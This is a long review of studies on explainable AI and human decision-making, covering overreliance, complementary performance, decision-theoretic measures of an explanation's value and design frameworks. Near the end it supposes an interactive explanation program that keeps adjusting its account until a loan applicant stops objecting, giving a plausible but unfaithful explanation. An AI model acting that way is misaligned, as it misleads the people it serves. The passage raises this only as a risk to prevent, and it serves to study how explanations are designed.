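| | Proxy task (183 people) | Decision task (65 people with explanations) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 5 | Examples 3.55, ingredients 3.40 | Examples 3.44, ingredients 3.68 |
| Preferred by | Examples 62% | Ingredients 63% |
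| Correct when the AI erred | Examples 40%, ingredients 41% | Examples 63%, ingredients 48% |

People preferred examples when they had to predict what the AI would decide, and ingredients when they had to decide for themselves. Results from the proxy task did not indicate that examples would help people catch the AI's mistakes. In the decision task, people trusted the ingredients more, even though they were worse at catching mistakes with them.

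Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from mental effort. People have to study the explanation to do the proxy task, but someone making a decision can ignore it and accept the recommendation. They also watched eleven people make the decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples, as people had in the proxy task, perhaps because talking made them pay more attention.

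The proxy and decision tasks differed in other ways, any of which could have contributed to the reversal in preferences. The researchers recruited separate groups, paid them different amounts and told only the proxy group the true fat content. The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, though, because the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. The comparison between examples and ingredients in the decision task is more reliable, since the same 65 people used both.

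This finding also limits what we can conclude from Colin and colleagues' experiment. They measured usefulness by accuracy on a proxy task, so a heatmap that helped people predict the husky classifier's answers might not help them decide when to accept those answers.

### Do people make better decisions?

Rudin recommends models simple enough to read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested how people use such models. Across four experiments, 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either how much each feature added to the price or only the prediction. The predictions were identical for almost every flat, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

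People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. On ordinary flats, everyone would have done better on average by copying the model's predictions.

The experiment also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see this figure corrected the prediction less than people who saw a black box, even though the figure could have alerted them to the problem. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices closer to the US average. For a less odd flat, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the size of the correction did not differ significantly between the two groups in either experiment.

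The researchers then looked for the reason. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

If someone first estimates $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million, the weight on the prediction is 0.5. This weight hardly differed between the two-feature model with visible workings and the eight-feature black box. But people who saw the workings corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth experiment, the disadvantage of seeing the workings essentially disappeared when participants saw a one-line note pointing out that the flat was unusual. The extra numbers had probably distracted people from the flat itself.

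A related problem is overreliance, which means following an AI recommendation when it is wrong. A bank that pays loan officers to review a model's recommendations presumably hopes that the officers and the model together will do better than either alone, which is called complementary performance. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed earlier experiments in which explanations had improved people's decisions, and found that the AI alone would nearly always have done better still.

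| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| Guessing income bracket | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the fat in meals | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Pricing homes (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

The last two rows come from Buçinca and colleagues and from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. In another experiment, on loan defaults, people with the AI's help scored 0.68 on a scale where people alone score 0 and the AI alone scores 1.

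When an AI is much more accurate than the people using it, anything that persuades them to follow it will improve their accuracy. In the meal experiment, people who saw explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw only the recommendations. But someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 75% of the time. An improvement like this doesn't show that anyone used the explanations to tell good advice from bad.

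Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. With or without explanations, people working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. But adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. They often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

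A beer review from their pilot study suggests how this happens. The review opened with praise and ended with criticism. If the explanation highlighted only the words that supported the AI's positive verdict, participants could easily stop reading after the first sentence. Highlighting the words for both verdicts reduced overreliance but didn't raise overall accuracy. In the main study, Bansal and colleagues explained both verdicts only when the AI was unsure, but this compromise produced no significant improvement either.

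Nguyen and colleagues got a more favourable result on everyday photographs. They weighted their results to match how often each kind of image occurs in the full dataset. A fixed cut-off on the classifier's confidence separated right labels from wrong ones with 81% accuracy. People who saw the confidence reached 85%, and people who also saw a heatmap reached up to 89%. But one of the heatmaps with which people beat the cut-off came from a program that finds the most prominent object in any picture and uses no information about the classifier. At least some of the benefit may therefore come from directing people's eyes to the object rather than from explaining the label.

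People given heatmaps did worse than the AI alone on photographs of dogs. The only group that beat the AI saw three similar photographs from the training data, and it scored 83% to the AI's 81%. When the researchers altered dog photographs to fool the AI, both heatmaps and similar photographs tended to make people accept its wrong answers. The similar photographs often showed a breed that looked almost identical to the right one.

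If people accept recommendations to save effort, making them think first might help. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports a test with 199 participants, who replaced the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a meal. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others saw it only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

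When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to replace, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. People who had to decide, wait or click before seeing it followed it 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. People with no AI found the right ingredient in 49% of these cases. Across all the questions, however, the delay made almost no difference (57% compared with 56%), presumably because it also made people slightly less likely to follow good advice. The experiment can't isolate the effect of explanations, because everyone who received the AI's help also received an explanation.

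When the AI made a mistake in this experiment, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have seen that one was missing. Most people who were shown the AI's suggestion right away still followed it.

### Crowdworkers, low stakes and old models

Most of these participants were crowdworkers. A loan officer who has read thousands of files might notice a nonsensical explanation that a crowdworker would miss. For this reason, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded 18 healthcare papers whose participants lacked relevant knowledge, such as laypeople asked to assess breast cancer predictions. Nguyen and colleagues' results also suggest that knowledge matters, since heatmaps were associated with better decisions about familiar objects but not about dog breeds.

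These experiments provide little evidence about how professionals would do. Nguyen and colleagues repeated theirs with eleven machine-learning researchers. The six who saw similar photographs were right 77% of the time, compared with 68% for the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps. Laypeople also did better with similar photographs than with heatmaps, but the groups of researchers are tiny, and an expert in machine learning is not necessarily an expert in the subject of the photographs. The experiments therefore can't show that explanations fail to help doctors or loan officers.

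The stakes were also low. In *To Trust or to Think*, for instance, the best performer in each batch won $3. People who could lose their jobs or harm a patient might study explanations more carefully, and several of these experiments suggest that attention makes a difference. But Buçinca and colleagues cite research showing that people avoid effortful thinking even in medical diagnosis. Professionals also have other cases waiting, unlike participants in a ten-minute experiment, so higher stakes may not be enough to make them read every explanation.

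All the experiments date from 2018 to 2021, and their models were simple or are now old. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used linear regression, and the image experiments used networks that current systems have long surpassed. But some of the findings probably don't depend on the model. Information overload, for instance, comes from how much people have to read. For the logic questions, Bansal and colleagues used written arguments rather than highlighted words, so their explanations were more like those a language model would give.

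Better models could make complementary performance harder to achieve. Suppose a model is right about 95 of 100 loans. A loan officer who catches two of its five mistakes but overrules three of its good decisions leaves the bank worse off. Bansal and colleagues chose a setting where the person and the AI were equally accurate, because each had more room to correct the other. They reasoned that explanations that add nothing there are unlikely to add much where one partner is far better. That is plausible for accuracy, but a bank may have other reasons to keep a person involved, such as needing someone to be accountable.

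People could also do some of the tasks well without help. Most adults can tell whether a beer review is positive, so they can learn little from an explanation. The clearest gains came where participants had something to discover, such as a classifier's use of snow or the features that distinguish two kinds of leaf. Participants in these cases understood the model better, which should help a developer find faults, but this is weaker evidence that the same heatmaps would help someone decide whether to accept a particular prediction.

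Explanations may fail to improve decisions because they contain nothing useful that people didn't already know, or because people don't use the information they contain. The fox heatmaps probably lacked the information participants needed, whereas the lists of ingredients contained it but people overlooked it. The first problem calls for a better explanation method, and the second for a better way of presenting the method's output. Comparing people's average accuracy with and without explanations can't distinguish between the two problems. Researchers would also need to know how well someone could have done by making perfect use of the explanation.

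## Can decision theory supply a common measure?

Decision theory lets researchers calculate how well someone could have done with perfect use of an explanation. The central idea is the value of information, the gain in expected payoff that an ideal decision-maker gets from a signal. Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025) apply this idea to XAI in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. Like Buchholz in his means-end account, they think an explanation should be judged by what somebody will do with it, but they express that judgment as a number. Some of their numbers come from calculations and others from experiments with people, but all are in the same units, so researchers can compare them directly.

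### Setting up the decision

The researcher first has to specify the decision the explanation is for. Suppose a loan officer receives a model's recommendation on each application. The state is the relevant fact she doesn't know yet, here whether the recommendation is right. Her action is to accept the recommendation or override it. The payoff scores each combination of action and state, with 1 for accepting a right recommendation or overriding a wrong one and 0 otherwise. The signal is everything she can see when she decides, which includes the applicant's file, the recommendation and perhaps an explanation.

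The ideal decision-maker, or ideal agent, knows how often each signal v occurs together with each state s. On seeing a signal, this agent works out the probability of each state by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected payoff:

p(s | v) = p(v, s) / p(v)

R(V) = average over signals v of the highest expected payoff that any action offers, given v

An agent who sees only the signals V can score at most R(V) on average. With no signal, the agent would have to choose the same action in every case, and R(∅) is the best average score possible that way. The value of information is R(V) − R(∅).

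Now suppose that 75% of applications are ordinary and the recommendation is right in 96% of them. The other 25% are unusual, perhaps because the applicant earns money in several countries, and the recommendation is right in only 32% of those. The file shows which kind each application is. Someone who never opened the file would do best by always accepting the recommendation, and would score 0.75 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.80. The ideal agent reads the file, accepts the recommendation for ordinary applications and overrides it for unusual ones, and scores 0.75 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.68 = 0.89.

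Real officers do something in between. Say they accept every ordinary recommendation but override only 40% of the unusual ones. They score 0.72 + 0.25 × (0.4 × 0.68 + 0.6 × 0.32) = 0.836. With an explanation that draws attention to the foreign income, they override 80% of the unusual ones and score 0.872. Hullman and colleagues define three values, which in this example are:

| Value | What it compares | Result |
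|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | An ideal agent with the file and one without it | 0.89 − 0.80 = 0.09 |
| Human-complementary | An ideal agent with the file and one who sees only the officers' unaided decisions | 0.89 − 0.836 = 0.054 |
| Behavioural | Officers with the explanation and officers without it | 0.872 − 0.836 = 0.036 |

With the explanation, the officers gained 3.6 percentage points, two-thirds of the 5.4 points they could still have gained.

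The human-complementary value measures the information missing from people's decisions, and people can make mistakes without missing any. Officers who got everything backwards, overriding every ordinary recommendation and accepting every unusual one, would score 0.11. An ideal agent who knew their habit could reverse each decision and score 0.89, so their human-complementary value would be zero. These officers already have the information but need to learn how to use it.

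Hullman and colleagues also separate what an explanation contains by itself, which they call the independent part, from what it might help people find in the file, which they call the contextual part. Suppose the explanation flags half of the unusual applications and none of the ordinary ones. An ideal agent who saw only the flags would score 0.845, so the independent part is 0.045 of the theoretical value of 0.09. The other 0.045 is the contextual part, which people can get only by reading the file.

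### Why an ideal agent gains nothing from an explanation

The theoretical value in the table doesn't depend on the explanation at all, which seems odd for a measure of explanations. It follows from a short proof. Methods such as SHAP compute an explanation z from the features x and the prediction ŷ. An agent who has x and ŷ, and knows how the method works, could compute z too. Seeing z therefore changes no probabilities:

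p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ)

The same action remains best, with the same expected payoff. The explanation can't do harm either, since an ideal agent can ignore it.

This is a special case of a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. If you can produce one signal from another without learning anything more about the state, the derived signal is a "garbling" of the original, and the original is at least as useful for every decision. The theorem still holds when the garbling adds random noise, so it also covers LIME's random sampling. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) had already pointed out that explanations are garblings of the features and the prediction.

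In the blog post *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman argues that because no explanation method can raise a task's ceiling on performance, researchers should check that the ceiling is well above the no-information score before they test any methods on people. If it isn't, even a good method will look useless.

The proof also means that when an explanation improves someone's decisions, it must make up for a human limit. Hullman and colleagues describe a few such limits. Someone may take in the features imprecisely, like an officer who skims the file, or may know the odds but not always pick the best action. A person with no idea how features and predictions relate to outcomes is harder to help, because she has nothing to judge an explanation against. She needs direct information about the state, such as the chance that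 the recommendation is right.

Ignorance is probably the most important of these limits. The ideal agent knows in advance how features, predictions and outcomes are related, but hardly any real person does. The heatmaps that showed participants how the husky classifier used the background would be useless to an ideal agent, who would already know this. So the proof doesn't show that explanations contain nothing new for people.

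How often officers override unusual recommendations, 40% of the time without an explanation and 80% with one, depends on their psychology and isn't determined by the model. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefit of being right. In five experiments with 731 participants, people looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance on the AI in hard mazes, where checking its answer took much less effort than solving the maze, but not in easy ones. Overreliance also fell when explanations were easier to check and when the bonus for a right answer was larger.

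On this account, officers would override more of the unusual recommendations if the explanation saved them time or if mistakes had worse consequences for them. But a bank can't predict from the maze experiments whether the override rate would rise to 50% or 80%, so it would still have to run its own study.

The calculated value of an explanation has predicted behaviour in at least one case. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026), participants navigated an environment they could only partly see, and a computational model sorted explanations into good, medium and bad. People rated the better explanations as more helpful and took shorter paths when given them. The explanations could presumably tell participants about places they couldn't see, so this information might have been valuable even to an ideal agent.

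### Two experiments reanalysed

Hullman and colleagues applied their measures to two earlier experiments. In one, from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), crowdworkers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People who saw the model's prediction were right 61.9% of the time. This rose to 69.7% when they also saw two similar reviews as examples, and to 72.5% when they saw a heatmap of the ten words that mattered most to the model. The model alone was right 87% of the time.

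In the reanalysis, the estimated behavioural value was 0.10 for heatmaps and 0.08 for examples. People's decisions without explanations contained only about a fifth of the attainable information, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Heatmaps and examples by themselves contained 40% to 50% of that information.

But highlighting random words had a behavioural value of 0.07. The uncertainty ranges for real and random heatmaps overlap (0.07 to 0.13 and 0.03 to 0.10), so most of the benefit of the real heatmaps may not have depended on which words they highlighted. In Lai and Tan's data, both kinds of highlighting made people follow the model more often, 78.7% of the time with real heatmaps and 73.4% with random ones. As in the meal experiment, that alone could have raised their accuracy. A positive behavioural value therefore doesn't show that people learned anything from an explanation.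 Researchers need a dummy explanation for comparison, as Lai and Tan had.

The other reanalysis covers Bansal and colleagues' experiment with beer and book reviews, where the behavioural values were all between −0.02 and 0.01. With one exception, the explanations alone contained almost no information that people's own decisions lacked. Hullman and colleagues say that anyone who had applied their framework beforehand would have predicted the failure.

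That claim is a little too strong, partly because they already knew the result. They also base it on the explanation's independent value, but an explanation that contains little information by itself might still help people get more out of the review. Hullman and colleagues think most of the potential value in the fake-review task was of this contextual kind. A low independent value is a good reason to doubt that an explanation will help, but it doesn't prove that the explanation won't.

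This objection does not undermine their practical suggestion. A researcher can first collect decisions from people who see no explanations, then choose explanations that supply the information missing from those decisions. This requires one small study instead of a separate group of participants for each method.

### Stand-ins for people

Hullman and colleagues' other two demonstrations involved no human decisions, although the terms "human-complementary" and "behavioural" suggest otherwise.

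One was an audit of a model's training data. The researchers trained one text-generating model on toxic internet comments and another on harmless ones. An auditor saw a prompt and the text one of the models produced, and had to say whether that model's training data was toxic. In some conditions the auditor also saw descriptions of up to five features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into patterns.

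The descriptions of three features contained nearly all of the attainable information, but the auditor used hardly any of it. Accuracy didn't rise with one or two features, and rose by only 0.02 with three and 0.04 with five. Hullman and colleagues see room for measures, such as training, that would help auditors use more of the information.

The auditor, however, was Qwen3-14B, a language model prompted to answer yes or no. It had also written the feature descriptions. The results show how Qwen3-14B uses such descriptions, but we can't infer from them how a human auditor would.

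The medical demonstration used chest X-rays, with blood tests to establish whether the patient had a heart problem. A rule-based program derived the "human" decisions from radiologists' written reports, so no radiologist made the decisions that the researchers scored. The X-rays offered about 0.12 beyond what those decisions contained, and the explanations by themselves offered little.

The proof about ideal agents also doesn't cover the audit. It assumes that the agent could compute the explanation from the input and the output. In the audit, the explanation depends on activity inside the network, and the unknown state is which network produced the output. Two networks could produce the same sentence with different internal activity, so even an ideal auditor might learn something from the features. The proof better fits an officer reviewing a familiar model.

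### Designing explanations around what people lack

The value of information can guide the design of an explanation as well as its evaluation. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 421 people to estimate house prices from six features, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The researchers relabelled two of the features "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled their values so that people would struggle to interpret them. One AI used all six features and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the six-feature AI's data to make the two AIs about equally accurate.

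People improved slightly more with the six-feature AI, as the theory predicts. Their average error fell by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 with the other AI. The benefit depends on how much the AI and the person know between them, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also argues, and the AI's accuracy alone doesn't measure that.

Guo and colleagues then tested a modified version of SHAP that highlights the features through which the AI's estimate adds most to what people already know. They identified these features using the unaided guesses of an earlier group. With the six-feature AI, people who saw the highlights reduced their error by 6.9 points, compared with 5.9 for those who saw ordinary SHAP values and 6.0 for those who saw no explanation.

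The highlights added about one point. Guo and colleagues designed the experiment so that the AI had something to add, and they call the experiment a proof of concept. With the four-feature AI, people who saw the highlights improved by only 5.3 points, less than the average of 6.0 for everyone who used that AI. The highlights may have reduced the improvement when the AI had little to contribute.

In the same paper, Guo and colleagues reanalysed data from more than 5,000 people who had judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the attainable information. People's own decisions contained about 15%, rising to about 30% after they saw the AI's predictions. People had the information available but didn't use much of it, which average accuracy alone couldn't have shown.

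### Do people need to verify the advice?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a simpler theory, that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's recommendation. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out and highlights the path, anyone can trace the path to check it. If an AI highlights words in a review, people can't verify its recommendation from those words alone, because the rest of the review may contradict them.

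Fok and Weld reviewed 29 results from earlier studies, looking for complementary performance. They found it in all five cases where the explanation allowed verification. Of the other 24, 21 didn't show it, and three showed it even without the explanation. The pattern is striking, although five cases aren't many, and Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public.

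Hullman and colleagues disagree, arguing that an explanation can be useful without revealing the state, because explanations, predictions and features are correlated. In the loan example, an officer who sees "foreign income" highlighted can't verify whether this applicant will repay. But she may know that recommendations of this kind are usually wrong, and officers who act on this knowledge score 0.872 instead of 0.836. The highlighted punctuation in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system would help for the same reason.

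Part of the dispute comes from using different measures. Fok and Weld look for complementary performance, whereas the behavioural value only compares people who have an explanation with people who don't. Heatmaps for fake reviews have a positive behavioural value but don't produce complementary performance, because people using them reach 72.5%, well below the model's 87%.

Fok and Weld also allow for degrees of verification, and say an explanation may help if it only makes checking easier. If anything that shifts the odds counts as partial verification, they could accept the loan example. But then their theory would amount to little more than the claim that explanations help when they help people judge the advice. The narrower version, which requires that people can check the answer, makes a real prediction, but Hullman and colleagues' example shows that it can't hold in every case. It may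 still hold in most.

The two groups also agree that following an AI can be the right decision even when its advice turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications that get the same recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults. On the usual definition, an officer who followed the advice both times relied on the AI appropriately in one case and overrelied on it in the other, although nobody could have told the cases apart. Fok and Weld would rather judge her by whether following the AI was the better bet at the time. The ideal agent also chooses the better bet. In the worked example, it follows wrong advice in 3% of all cases, and no better policy is available.

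### What the calculation needs

To calculate any of these values, the researcher has to know the true state in past cases. A bank finds out whether the people it lent to defaulted, but never whether the people it refused would have repaid. Hullman and colleagues' biopsy example has the same problem, since a doctor who decides against the biopsy may never learn whether the patient was ill.

Somebody also has to choose the payoffs. In the biopsy example, a biopsy scores 0 if the patient is ill and −100 if not, while no biopsy scores −10 in either case. An ideal agent would then order a biopsy only when at least 90% sure of the disease, and would score the same for missing it as for rightly leaving a healthy patient alone. A doctor might well object, but she can do so only because the payoffs are written down. Hullman says that in many user studies, by contrast, researchers give participants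 one scoring rule, or none, and then judge them by another, so people who pursued a different goal can look irrational.

Hullman and colleagues offer a way to compare signals when the payoffs are unknown. When the state is binary, every set of payoffs reduces to a mixture of simple ones, each defined by the probability at which the best action switches. If one signal is at least as valuable as another at every switching point, it is at least as valuable for any payoffs. Often, though, one signal will be better at some switching points and worse at others, and then the choice depends on the payoffs.

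Their other suggestion, reporting a signal's lowest value over all switching points, is less helpful. Suppose wrongly overriding a recommendation is so harmful that an officer should override only when the recommendation has less than a 30% chance of being right. Even for unusual applications the chance is 32%, so she should accept every recommendation, and reading the file is worth nothing. The full range of switching points always includes some this extreme, so the lowest value is always zero. The bank would first have to decide which switching points are realistic.

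Texts and images pose a different problem. No two hotel reviews are the same, so an ideal agent fitted to the data could memorise the answer for each one and score 100%. Hullman and colleagues therefore sort similar reviews into groups. They look for the grouping that gives the highest score, provided that the score on the data used for fitting is less than 0.01 above the score on the remaining data.

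The ceiling applies to someone who knows only which group a review belongs to, so participants who read the whole review could in principle beat it. The proof about ideal agents also no longer holds, because a prediction based on the full text may contain information that group membership doesn't. Hullman and colleagues accept this and say that user studies should show participants the coarsened material. This would be an odd way to test radiologists, because they would have to diagnose a blend of several patients' X-rays. Participants in both reanalysed experiments had read full reviews, so the ceilings for those experiments are estimates rather than strict limits.

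Some uses of explanations don't fit the framework easily. Hullman points out that researchers can score beliefs as well as actions, for example by asking an auditor how likely it is that a model was trained on toxic data and rewarding accurate probabilities. This works for understanding a particular fact, but not for a scientist who wants to understand a model before she knows which facts will matter. Researchers could invent a payoff for her, such as a point for every distinct concept she finds in the model, but Hullman and colleagues would be more convinced if her discoveries improved the model.

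Decision theory only partly covers contesting a decision. If an applicant suspects that her file contains a clerical error, there is a true state (the error exists or it doesn't), an action (she disputes the refusal or lets it go) and a plausible payoff. But she might instead argue that the bank should not count a card she closed years ago, and no later outcome can show whether she is right. US law also entitles her to the principal reasons for the refusal even if she never means to borrow again and the notice would therefore have a behavioural value of zero.

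## Can findings about people be built into the design of explanations?

A designer at the bank who has read the psychology still has to decide what to put on the loan officer's screen. Researchers in human-computer interaction have published procedures for making that decision. Some begin with the questions people ask, and others with theories of reasoning, the goals of the people involved or the way an organisation works. The procedures are detailed, but the evidence that they lead to better explanations is mostly weak.

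### Starting with the question

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, compiled a bank of questions users might ask about an AI system. (This is Sarah Miller, not the Miller who surveyed the social sciences.) They sorted existing XAI methods by the form of explanation a user would see, then matched each form to the questions it can answer. Six of their nine question categories depend on such methods.

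| Question | In the loan example | Techniques that can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How does it work? | What does the model look at overall? | A ranking of features for the whole model, or rules that approximate it |
| Why this? | Why is her score 65%? | A feature attribution, or a rule that covers her case |
| Why not that? | Why didn't she get the loan? | Features that would change the output, or a similar case with a different output |
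| What if? | What if her income rose? | A plot of the output as one feature changes |
| How to be that? | What would get her the loan? | A counterfactual explanation |
| How to still be this? | How much more debt could an approved applicant take on? | Rules that guarantee the output, or similar cases with the same output |

The other three categories cover the training data, the output and the system's performance. Descriptions are enough to answer those.

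Liao and colleagues then interviewed 20 designers and other product staff at IBM. The interviewees listed questions that users ask about their products and went through cards showing the question bank. The interviews produced 170 user questions, 124 of which fitted the nine categories. The researchers set aside 22 of the others as specific to one product, such as a request to summarise an article. From the remaining 24, they identified five new kinds of question, including questions about how the system changes over time.

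The original categories therefore covered 73% of the questions, or 84% when product-specific questions are excluded. But some of the 170 questions came up after the interviewees had seen the cards, which could have raised these figures. Liao and colleagues also acknowledge that they learned about users only through designers, all of whom worked at one company.

The interviews showed where the techniques fall short. Users of every product asked why the system had produced a particular output, often after a surprising result, but they wanted to know why it hadn't produced the one they expected. One interviewee, who worked on a stock management tool, complained that LIME might identify a garment's boot cut as the reason it wouldn't sell without showing whether a skinny cut would have sold better.

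Interviewees repeatedly ranked questions about performance last, and several dismissed confidence scores because users didn't know what to do with them. In decision theory, the chance that a recommendation is right is among the most useful things to know, but a figure of 67% is useful only to someone who knows at what probability she should change her decision. A designer could supply that threshold along with the score.

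The explanation users need also depends on what they will do next. A manager using supply-chain software can do nothing if bad weather will delay a shipment, but might be able to fix a different cause of delay with just a phone call.

Liao and colleagues suggest that a designer first find out which question users mainly ask, then look up the techniques that could answer it. The designer and a data scientist then pick one technique and rework its output until it answers the question in terms users understand. Liao and colleagues didn't test this process, so their study can't show whether it leads to better explanations.

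A designer can also start from theories of reasoning, as Wang and colleagues do. They reviewed theories of how people make decisions and found many steps in human reasoning that XAI methods don't support. Their framework connects patterns of reasoning to XAI techniques, and a designer can derive interface features from those connections. For example, if loan officers tend to look for evidence that confirms their first impression, the interface might put the evidence against that impression at the top.

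This approach can suggest a problem before anyone has interviewed a user, and it can narrow down the designs worth testing, but someone still has to test them. The same theory, for example, would also support hiding the model's recommendation until the officer has made her own decision. In the meal experiment, that kind of delay reduced overreliance with almost no effect on overall accuracy.

### From understanding to what people want

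People often want an explanation because it helps them reach a further goal. A regulator, for example, may ask how a model works to find out whether it is fair. Langer and colleagues describe the steps that connect an explanation method to such a goal. The method provides information, the recipient uses it to understand the system better, and this understanding affects whether she gets what she wanted. The context influences both how well she understands the information and how much that understanding helps her.

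A designer can follow the chain backwards. If the regulator wants the model to be fair, she first has to understand whether it treats similar people differently. She needs comparisons across many applicants for that, so a method that explains one refusal at a time is a poor choice. Langer and colleagues describe the goal as to "assess and increase" a system's fairness. An explanation may let the regulator assess fairness, but somebody then has to change the model to increase it.

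The chain is probably most useful for finding out why an explanation failed. In the experiment with New York flats, seeing the workings of the simpler model helped people predict its output but not judge when to follow it. The failure came at a step after understanding, so a clearer display of the same numbers would not have fixed it.

This result also counts against any simple version of the chain in which more understanding brings people closer to their goals. Langer and colleagues can reply that context matters, but they don't specify how much. They offer the chain as a guide for experiments and did not test it. They used what they call "mostly common-sense" judgement to assign some of the goals to groups of people.

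### Looking beyond the model

Sometimes people ignore an explanation because of how their workplace operates. *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Saha and colleagues, 2023) describes a technology company that spent $5 million on a system to recommend prices to its sales staff. The system, which the paper calls Kuro, was 90% accurate and displayed its confidence and the three most important features next to each price. Only 10% of the sellers used it, and only 2% of those found it useful.

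One of the researchers spent a year working with the company. Junior sellers thought of Kuro as "godlike" and avoided it because they felt unable to disagree with it, while senior sellers thought they knew better. Anyone who overrode a price faced audits and escalations. The designers had also imagined one seller consulting one AI, but teams of about five served each client and discussed prices together.

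The sellers wanted to know how their colleagues had responded to Kuro's recommendations, so the researchers asked them to record borderline cases in a shared spreadsheet, noting whether they had accepted the price and giving a tweet-length reason. The spreadsheet had over 400 entries within a week, and use of Kuro rose to 42%. After the company built the same information into Kuro, use reached 87%.

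The increase is large, but the study had no comparison group, and a year of interviews and workshops may have changed the sellers' attitudes too. Higher use also doesn't show that the sellers set better prices. A junior seller who sees that a senior colleague accepted a price may copy the colleague, and then both will be wrong whenever Kuro is wrong. The sellers said they understood Kuro better, but people often overestimate how well they understand things.

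Even so, decision theory gives a reason to take the result seriously. An ideal agent could compute a SHAP explanation for herself, but she couldn't work out that a client had just lost its biggest customer if Kuro's data didn't include that fact. She could learn it from a colleague's note. The notes explain little about how Kuro works, but they may contain information that no explanation of the model could supply.

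Ehsan and colleagues turned this experience into a framework for charting what they call the sociotechnical gap, the distance between what a system can do and what the people around it need. On the technical side, a team examines the data, the model and the explanations. On the social side, it examines how far people trust the AI, what they need in order to act on an explanation, and whether the organisation's incentives conflict with their own. The team starts from existing documents and questionnaires, including Liao and colleagues' question bank, and returns to each topic until it stops learning anything new. The aim is to find where a partial fix would help most. Ehsan and colleagues don't expect to close the gap permanently, because people's needs keep changing.

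The second case was a prototype that analysed Facebook posts that psychiatric patients had volunteered. The researchers tested it with clinicians in 13 individual interviews and in focus groups with 13 participants. Clinicians doubted that posts reflect a patient's real life, and worried that patients would censor themselves if they knew their doctors were reading. Therapists also wanted to know whether a psychiatrist had seen the same warning sign and chosen to ignore it. Ehsan and colleagues suggest changes, such as adding the AI's findings to the notes of team meetings, but don't report testing them.

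Neither case can test the framework, because the researchers derived it from both. They also applied it to a third case, an AI system for managing firewalls at a cybersecurity company, and asked the people involved whether they found the framework useful. That is a better test, though it doesn't compare the framework with another use of the same time.

### Explanations that respond to the recipient

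A designer who uses the question bank chooses the question in advance, for a typical user. But Liao and colleagues found that one question often leads to another, and they argue that explanations need to be interactive. Rohlfing and colleagues see explanation as co-construction, meaning that the explainer and the recipient produce it together. The recipient's questions and signs of confusion change the explanation as it proceeds. This approach is the basis of a research centre at the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld.

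Suppose the bank's program tells the applicant that her debt was too high. She asks which debts were counted. The program lists her accounts, and she notices a card that she closed years ago. She now needs to know how to correct the record. A fixed explanation that told her to reduce her debt would have described the model accurately, but she might never have discovered the error.

The program still has to judge whether she has understood, and a nod is poor evidence because of the illusion of explanatory depth. A greater danger is that it might keep adjusting its explanation until she stops objecting. If she readily believes that her income was too low, the conversation could end there, with an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. To prevent this, the program should adapt only which true statements it makes and how it words them. It could also finish with the kind of examination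 Walton proposes.

People who can ask questions usually receive more information and spend longer on it. An experiment on co-construction therefore has to separate the effect of adapting the explanation from the effect of the extra information and time. A fair comparison would give another group the same information in a fixed order, for the same length of time.

Miller proposes a larger change, which he calls evaluative AI. The system gives evidence for and against the hypotheses a person is considering, instead of recommending a decision and justifying it. A loan officer who suspects that an applicant will default might see that missed payments support her suspicion and that ten years in the same job count against it. She could then ask for evidence on another possibility, such as the applicant repaying a smaller loan.

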